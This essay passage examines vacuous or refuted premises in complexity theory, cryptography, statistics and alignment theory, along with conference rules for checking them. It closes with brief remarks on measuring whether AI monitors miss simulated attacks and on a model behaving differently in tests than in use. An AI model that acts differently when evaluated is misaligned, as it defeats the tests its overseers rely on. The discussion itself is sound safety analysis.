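If the reduction works both ways, the faster algorithm carries over to the other problem. GeomBase now has an algorithm with an exponent below 2, and finding the shortest cycle in a network, which is equivalent to APSP, has one with an exponent below 3. If the reduction works only one way, as with three points on a line, the faster algorithm does not carry over. A fast method for 3SUM handles points of the form (x, x³), but not points in general. The best known algorithm for those still takes about n² steps, though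 the evidence that nothing faster exists no longer holds. The lower bound could still be true because, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a false hypothesis does not make its implications false.

A premise can also fail in part. In 2019, van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed three conjectures about multiplying matrices when the algorithm receives a hint about its next input. A later algorithm refutes them only when the matrices are very long and thin. The main lower bounds from 2019 use wider matrices, so the algorithm does not affect them. Another result had ruled out data structures that answer questions about distances in a changing network almost instantly and process each change in noticeably fewer than n² steps. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the surviving cases of the conjectures still rule out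 processing each change in n^1.87 steps.

A weaker hypothesis could also replace a refuted one. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps and APSP about n^2.5. The reduction from 3SUM to points on a line preserves the n^1.5 bound, but other reductions weaken their bounds considerably. One reduces APSP to finding a triangle whose three weights add up to zero. It turns an algorithm that solves the triangle problem in about n^(3−δ) steps into one that solves APSP in about n^(3−δ/3). If APSP needs about n^2.5 steps, δ can be at most 1.5, so the triangle problem needs at least about n^1.5 steps. This bound is vacuous, because reading the problem's input already takes about n² steps.

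### The list of losses

Alman and Vassilevska Williams sorted the affected problems into those that gain an algorithm and those that only lose a lower bound. They also listed hypotheses that their method didn't affect, but parts of that list soon went out of date. They left open whether similar methods apply to k-SUM, the version of 3SUM with k numbers, when k is at least 4. Later in October, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) announced a refutation of the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k.

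The exponential time hypothesis was disproved in the same month. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a proof that this is false, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. A stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore also false, and many lower bounds have lost their basis, including one for finding two perpendicular vectors in a list.

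Fischer tried to recover as many of the geometric results as he could by replacing the premise. His new premise concerns finding k equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 7, 9 and 11, in a set of whole numbers up to N. It states that for some k of 4 or more, no algorithm can do this in time N^c with c below 2. In one of the old proofs, a long rod has to slide from one room to another through three walls with small holes. It fits only if a straight line passes through one hole in each wall. Fischer uses k walls, and the proof still works. The new premise restored lower bounds for 19 geometric problems, though not for finding three points on a line.

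The repair seems to have lasted about a month. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another shared premise, about finding groups of points that are fully connected by links joining three or more points at a time. The paper lists many lower bounds that "have now lost their basis" and names Fischer's geometric problems among those affected. It also has a theorem about finding equally spaced numbers.

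Some researchers now want lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the old chains of reductions as intact, "but with no valid source of hardness", and looks for a new source. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) acknowledges that such bounds for general computers are far beyond current techniques, so it studies restricted ones, but the restriction is also a premise. For example, researchers proved long ago that 3SUM takes on the order of n² steps for algorithms that learn about the numbers only by testing weighted sums of three of them. That theorem is still true and not vacuous, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which isn't of that kind.

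Shared conjectures can also turn out to be true. Gasarch says that the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to satisfy most of the constraints in a certain kind of puzzle, has been proved, so the theorems that assumed it no longer need it as a premise.

### Naor's ranking of assumptions

Security proofs in cryptography are also reductions. They turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem assumed to be hard, such as factoring a large number. Schemes have relied on many such assumptions, and in 2003 Moni Naor proposed ranking the assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false.

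Assumptions in the top rank can be tested with a short public challenge. To test whether factoring is hard, a referee publishes the product of two large random primes. Anyone who claims to have a fast method sends back the factors, and the referee checks them with a single multiplication. Checking takes more work in the next rank. If the assumption is that nobody can tell two kinds of data apart, someone who guesses right 51% of the time needs about 10,000 guesses to distinguish the result from luck. In lower ranks, the referee may need as much time to check an attack as the attack itself takes.

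Some assumptions fit none of these ranks. Under a "knowledge of exponent" assumption, anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know a secret exponent behind them. More exactly, for every program that produces such pairs, there is a second program that outputs the exponent when given the same input. To refute this, someone has to find a program for which no second program exists, and no list of challenges and answers can show that none exists.

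Recent attacks illustrate the difference between the ranks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened HAWK and recover the keys within hours. The AES result is a subtler speedup. The proof assistant Lean can help verify it, but experts still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

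A conjecture can also be refuted without the refutation being made public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Until more details are public, outsiders can't tell which security proofs rely on a refuted assumption.

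### Proofs that assume an ideal random function

Many cryptographic schemes use a hash function, a program that turns any message into a short string that looks random. To prove such a scheme secure, cryptographers often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits when an input is repeated. Users then run the scheme with an ordinary hash function and hope that the proof is still evidence of security.

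Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved in 1998 that it may mean nothing. They constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. The idea is to take a secure signature scheme and add a foolish rule:

1. Before signing a message, treat the message as a program and run it with its own text as input.
2. Compare the output with the hash of the message.
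3. If they are equal, publish the secret key. Otherwise, sign as usual.

With a random oracle and 256-bit hashes, any particular message triggers the rule with probability 1 in 2^256. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message. Running this code on its own text outputs the hash of the message, which triggers the rule, and the signer publishes the key. The actual proof needs another step so that the signer can check the program's output quickly, however slow the hash function is.

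Theorems about random oracles are not vacuous, because a trusted server that picks a random answer to each new question and stores it would meet their premise. They can therefore have grade 4. But the further premise that every scheme stays secure when a real hash function replaces the oracle has grade 1. An ordinary scheme without a foolish rule may stay secure after the replacement, but usually nobody has proved whether it does. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what followed from their theorem, so the paper prints their conclusions separately.

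### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes started a long argument in 2004 with *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. Among other complaints, they objected to using the word "proof" for results that depend on an unproved assumption and a simplified model of the attacker.

Security proofs are sometimes wrong. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for encryption, along with a security proof, and the method entered industry standards. In 2001, Victor Shoup found that the proof didn't establish the strongest kind of security that people had attributed to the method. Other researchers soon proved that security for RSA, the main system that used the method, but with a weaker numerical guarantee.

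The other complaint was that the proofs' numerical guarantees were too weak. The original proof for a common way of signing with RSA turns an attack on the scheme into a method for breaking RSA, but the method takes longer than the attack by a factor of up to the number of hashes the attacker computes. Suppose breaking RSA takes 2^112 steps. An attack of 2^56 steps could compute up to 2^56 hashes, so the resulting method could take 2^112 steps, and the proof doesn't rule the attack out. A thousand processors that each do a billion steps per second would finish such an attack in about 20 hours. The scheme may be far stronger than the proof shows. Many generalization bounds also guarantee too little.

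Goldreich's 2006 reply, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, defends rigorous proof as the basis of the field and accuses Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical mistakes. The two sides also disagreed about random oracles. The critics of provable security thought the 1998 counterexample was too contrived to worry about, since nobody would build such a signer. Although Goldreich defended rigorous proof, he did not accept a proof with a random oracle as sufficient evidence that a real scheme is secure.

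Koblitz and Menezes seem right about weak numbers and about the word "proof". But their examples also support writing proofs down, since Shoup could find the gap because the claim was precise enough to check.

### Whether shared premises get more scrutiny

One might expect researchers to try to refute a named premise that many theorems share, but not a premise made for a single paper. The examples fit the first expectation fairly well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar methods with other algebraic identities before the model succeeded. Within weeks of the 3SUM hypothesis being refuted, researchers had attacked neighbouring hypotheses and listed what depended on them.

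Still, researchers relied on the 3SUM hypothesis for three decades while it was false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident of several such assumptions, but didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon. They lasted another ten years, and each new theorem that relied on them during that time made them look more established without adding evidence that they were true.

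In 1998, Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka introduced two knowledge-of-exponent assumptions to prove a theorem about zero-knowledge protocols, which convince someone of a fact without revealing anything else. Six years later, Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio showed that the second assumption is false if computing discrete logarithms, a standard problem, is hard. The assumption concerned programs that receive g, g^a, g^b and g^(ab), with arithmetic in a suitable finite system, and output a pair C and C^b. According to the assumption, for any such program, a second program can find the exponent c for which C = g^c. But a program can produce a valid pair by copying g^a and g^(ab) from its input. The second program would then have to find a, which nobody can compute if discrete logarithms are hard. The 1998 theorem was therefore vacuous, and Bellare and Palacio repaired it with a modified assumption.

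The "reasonable off-policy" premise for Self-AIXI has a similar history. Catt and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and within about two years Meulemans and colleagues had shown that it can fail. They were trying to improve the agent, as Bellare and Palacio were trying to improve the theorem. In both cases, the people who tested the premise wanted to build on the result. If nobody builds on a paper, its premise may never be tested this way and so never be refuted, and these examples can't show how often that happens.

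It also matters whether an assumption is stated precisely enough for anyone to recognize a refutation. Bellare and Palacio could refute the assumption, even though it fitted none of Naor's ranks, because it was stated exactly. In debate theory, a proof or a counterexample could settle whether finding a suitable estimator must take exponential time. Neither could yet settle whether most real questions have stable arguments, because nobody has specified which questions count or how stable the arguments must be.

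## How often authors check, and whether unrealistic assumptions matter

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers in alignment theory, or in machine learning theory generally, give an example that meets their theorems' premises. The closest evidence comes from applied statistics, where the premises are about data and a researcher can often check them in minutes.

### Thirty researchers and made-up data

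Most statistical methods depend on assumptions. The classic t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, is exact only if the measurements in each group are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in both groups. Published articles seldom mention whether the data meet these conditions. Researchers may check and submit only the papers whose data pass, or they may not check.

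Reading more articles can't settle which explanation is right, so Hoekstra, Kiers and Johnson (2012) observed 30 researchers in their usual workplaces, analyzing fictitious data as they would their own. The researchers rarely checked the assumptions. Nimon (2012), in *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses Across the General Linear Model*, cites the study as evidence that articles rarely report assumptions and that some researchers may not know the remedies when an assumption fails. With only 30 participants, any percentage from the study could be off by up to 18 points. The participants may also have taken less care than usual because the data were made up, or more care because someone was studying them.

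People can also check the wrong thing. *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice*, a review of common misconceptions, explains that linear regression rests on four assumptions and tolerates mild violations of them. One standard assumption is that the errors (the gaps between the observations and the true regression line) are normally distributed, but the variables themselves don't have to be. Suppose a treatment adds 20 points to a test score, half the participants receive it, and the remaining variation is normal with a standard deviation of 5. The errors are then exactly normal, but the scores form two separate humps, so someone who tested the scores for normality would reject a valid analysis.

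Even a test of the right assumption may not show whether a violation matters. After a million flips, a standard test will almost certainly flag a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time as biased, though that bias is harmless for most purposes. After 20 flips, the test will more often than not miss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The Psychonomic Society's *Why you should check–not just test–your statistical assumptions* summarizes advice from a researcher named Shatz, who recommends also looking at graphs and the size of the violation. For example, a researcher can hide a plot of the real data among plots of simulated data that meet the assumption. If few people can pick out the real one, the violation is probably mild. Shatz also wants researchers to report which assumptions they checked and how.

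None of this shows how often alignment theorists check their assumptions. They usually state their assumptions, which makes checking easier, but they often have no data to check them against. The study by Hoekstra and colleagues suggests that researchers may skip even a quick check if nobody asks for it.

A real count wouldn't take much work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has published a list of all 1,665 submissions to its 2027 meeting. A random sample of 100 would show the share of papers that give a witness, to within about 10 percentage points. The auditor would have to set aside theorems with obvious witnesses, such as those about all lists of n numbers, and check that the examples given for the rest each meet every premise at once. STOC covers little alignment theory, but that literature is small enough for someone to read most of it.

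### What machine learning conferences ask of a theorem

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required a checklist with every paper submitted in 2026 and rejected papers without one. In the item on theory, authors state whether each result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". The theorem from the first section about functions that turn out to be constant would pass, because its assumptions are explicit and its proof is correct.

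The item on limitations comes closer. It tells authors to point out strong assumptions, such as independence or a well-specified model, and to consider how these might fail in practice and what would follow. An author who did this thoroughly in the constant-function example would find that every non-constant function on the real line violates the condition. But an author can easily write that the noise might not be independent in practice without ever looking for a case where all the premises hold. NeurIPS does reduce the risk of admitting limitations by telling reviewers not to penalize authors for it.

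NeurIPS also has separate guidelines for theory papers. Reviewers should care most about whether the mathematics is correct, and they shouldn't mark a paper down for lacking experiments. They should weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". Following those norms is reasonable, since a newcomer shouldn't have to defend premises that everyone else uses. But it also protects a premise from scrutiny just because it is common, and the 3SUM hypothesis was common for three decades even though it was false.

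ICML asked its 2026 reviewers whether proofs are "correct and based on reasonable assumptions", without defining "reasonable". It also counts removing restrictive assumptions from earlier results as a form of originality, which encourages later researchers to examine a result's assumptions but gives its original authors little reason to do so. In 2024, ICML asked authors to state all assumptions and include complete proofs, in guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist. Its 2026 author instructions contain no checklist for theory.

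None of these rules requires an example that meets the premises. ICML already requires position papers to include a section on opposing views, and a conference could just as easily require theory papers to name an object that meets every premise of the main theorem and describe what the theorem implies about it, or else admit that no such object is known. Without the requirement to describe the implications, a constant function would be an acceptable answer. Under this rule, Catt and colleagues would have had to write in 2023 that they knew of no policy class that met the premises of their theorem about Self-AIXI. Readers of later papers would have known from that one sentence that the question was open.

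Conferences might automate some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS in which a language model reviewed authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. Such an assistant could easily flag a paper that gives no example satisfying its assumptions, but confirming that an example does satisfy them requires mathematics that is sometimes hard.

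### STOC's experiment

STOC changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organizers worried about the number of submissions, their quality, and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

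After long debates, STOC's 99-member program committee voted for five rules, which it regards as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, so that they stand behind their work.
- All submissions are public.
- Each submission comes with a video in which an author explains the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, and should disclose how they did.

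The video requirement is the rule most likely to reveal that an author doesn't understand a theorem. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, its importance, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. An AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk on camera. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If each of the 1,665 submissions has a 25-minute video, watching them all once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member.

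People often explain a theorem by working through an example, and an author who tried this might discover that no example exists. But the instructions don't ask for one, and the audience of a recording can't ask questions. In the story about the thesis on constant functions, a committee member's question exposed the problem. Audiences can ask such questions at the conference talks, but by then STOC has already accepted the paper.

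An author can also understand a proof perfectly and still not know whether anything interesting meets its premises, which is a different failure from the one the video rule is meant to address. Jeremy Alm was probably in this position when he wrote his dissertation.

Making submissions public may do more to expose premises that nothing satisfies. Outsiders can look for examples that satisfy the premises or for contradictions among them, and reviewers can give a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. STOC also requires proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims, but a vacuous theorem can have such a proof. STOC plans to announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet about what reviewers and readers catch under these rules.

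### Friedman's defence

A theorist whose premises fail in the real world can reply that this doesn't matter. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this reply in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He argued that a model should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions are. Pragcap's *On the the misuse of theoretical models in finance and economics* quotes a summary of this argument by one of its critics, the Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer. One of Friedman's examples is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict quite well by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each one, although no player does.

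Friedman was right that every model leaves things out, so an unrealistic assumption doesn't by itself refute a model. For example, theories that assume normally distributed reward-model scores can be useful over the range where researchers have found that a normal curve fits.

However, Friedman's defence does not work for a theorem whose premises contradict each other. Such premises imply every prediction and its opposite, so a correct prediction is no evidence for them. The defence applies only to premises that could be true of something, even if they are false of the system in question. The assumption that judges are independent meets this condition, but it fails Friedman's test as well as being unrealistic, because Kohli's panel of language models was right much less often than independence predicts.

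### Models that change colour

Pfleiderer (2020) objects in *Chameleons* to how economists use Friedman's argument. Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have only dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model", perhaps only to explore what follows from some assumptions. Other people then write that "Q shows X", which is short for "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions". Some readers begin to treat X as a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, the model's supporters reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. So people use the model to guide policy but treat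 it as a thought experiment when someone criticizes it.

Pfleiderer rejects the idea that all models have equal standing until someone has tested them. He also rejects the excuse that an assumption is standard in the literature, which is close to the criterion NeurIPS gives its reviewers. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014), a blog post about an earlier version of Pfleiderer's paper, takes a position between his and Friedman's. It argues that how much the assumptions matter depends on how people use the model, and increases with the stakes.

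Alignment theorems can also become chameleons. This happens to the power-seeking theorem if someone cites it to predict what advanced AI will do, then calls it only an explanation when a critic brings up Thorstad's Dreamland. The original paper cautions against using the theorem to make such predictions. The Self-AIXI theorem was partly shortened in the way Pfleiderer describes when a later paper mentioned its assumptions but left out that no agent was known to meet them.

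A simple safeguard is to ask the person applying a theorem to restate its premises for the actual system. For example, "debate rewards honesty" becomes "debate rewards honesty if the arguments our models make are stable and our judges are right often enough". This makes it clear that both conditions still need evidence.

### Inexact premises as a guide to design

A defence of theorems that differs from Friedman's appears in the online forum discussion about proofs in alignment, the source of the first section's example of a Newtonian world. Its author wants to start from the weakest premises that describe our universe, prove something simple, and test the result by experiment before building further theorems on it. The author also wants experiments to confirm that the premises hold. If the premises turn out to be false, the author thinks the theorist chose them badly and doesn't consider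 this a fault of theorems in general.

The author's main example is computer science. Real computers have limited memory and occasionally make errors, yet theorems about idealized computers apply to them with minor adjustments. The author concludes from this that it isn't that hard to choose premises that describe reality.

That conclusion seems too optimistic for AI safety. Theorems about computation fit real computers partly because engineers build computers to fit them. Chip designers, for example, work hard to make sure that a memory cell keeps its value. Nobody built the world so that agents can recover from every mistake, or trained language models so that their errors would be independent. The author also notes that some theorems about rational choice assume that an agent can rank all outcomes and that the ranking never changes, though human preferences are more complicated than that.

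But the comparison also shows that a theorem with a false premise can be useful, because engineers can learn from it what they would have to make true. For example, if noise on a line comes in bursts, nine copies of a message sent one after another may all be damaged together, and the jury theorem doesn't apply. The sender can space the copies out so that a single burst hits only one of them, which brings the errors much closer to independence. Similarly, researchers who draw examples at random from a fixed dataset make the draws independent by construction. The forum author hopes to use theorems this way, by finding out which kinds of training select for safe behavior and then setting up the training accordingly.

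This works only if being close to the premise is nearly as good as meeting it. That is roughly true for spaced-out messages, where a little remaining correlation makes the majority only slightly less reliable. But the guarantee in Kosoy's theorem can fail even if the advisor makes fatal errors only very rarely.

Other participants in the discussion doubted that proofs would matter much in practice. One noted that a blockchain project built around formal proofs has not overtaken Ethereum, a less carefully built rival that has lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and other security failures. They acknowledged that Ethereum had the advantage of being first. The example is about which product wins customers, so it is little evidence of whether the proofs made the other system safer.

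### Predictions that nobody can afford to test

Testing a theorem's predictions can replace checking its premises when the theorem makes many predictions, the outcomes are known quickly, the test cases resemble the cases that matter, and errors do little harm. Picking the best of 32 answers to maths problems meets these conditions. If the theory is wrong, a few answers are worse than expected, and the developer finds out the same day.

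A theorem that rules out a catastrophe is hard to test safely by its predictions. If it implies that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 uses without one would support this with 95% confidence. But if the risk is in fact one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that those 3,000 uses include at least one catastrophe, and that is how we would learn that the theorem had failed. Stopping early doesn't help much, because 100 uses without a catastrophe only rule out risks above about 3%.

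Judging a model by its predictions is trial and error, so it relies on the assumption, examined in the section on ergodicity, that no mistake is permanent. For example, a person in front of the two doors can't test a theory about them by opening one, because a wrong choice could be permanent.

One participant in the forum discussion responded to the worry that we may get only one try at building advanced AI by suggesting that people work on getting more tries. That is good advice where it is feasible, for instance by testing systems first where a failure would do little damage. The defence's author agreed that experiments should refine theories and expected AI to develop slowly enough to allow several tries, but thought theory would be most valuable if there were only one or a few. They therefore disagree mostly about how many mistakes the world can survive, which no theorem in this area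 settles.

In such cases, testing the premises is often safer than testing the conclusion, which is the reverse of Friedman's advice. Engineers can run two detectors on recordings of dangerous inputs and count how often both miss, without putting anyone at risk. Researchers can measure whether two AI monitors overlook the same simulated attacks, or whether debaters' arguments are stable on questions with known answers.

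Some premises can't be tested this way either, such as that an advisor never makes a fatal error. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use. If neither the premises nor the conclusion can be tested safely, the theorem may still explain something or suggest a design, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular system is safe.
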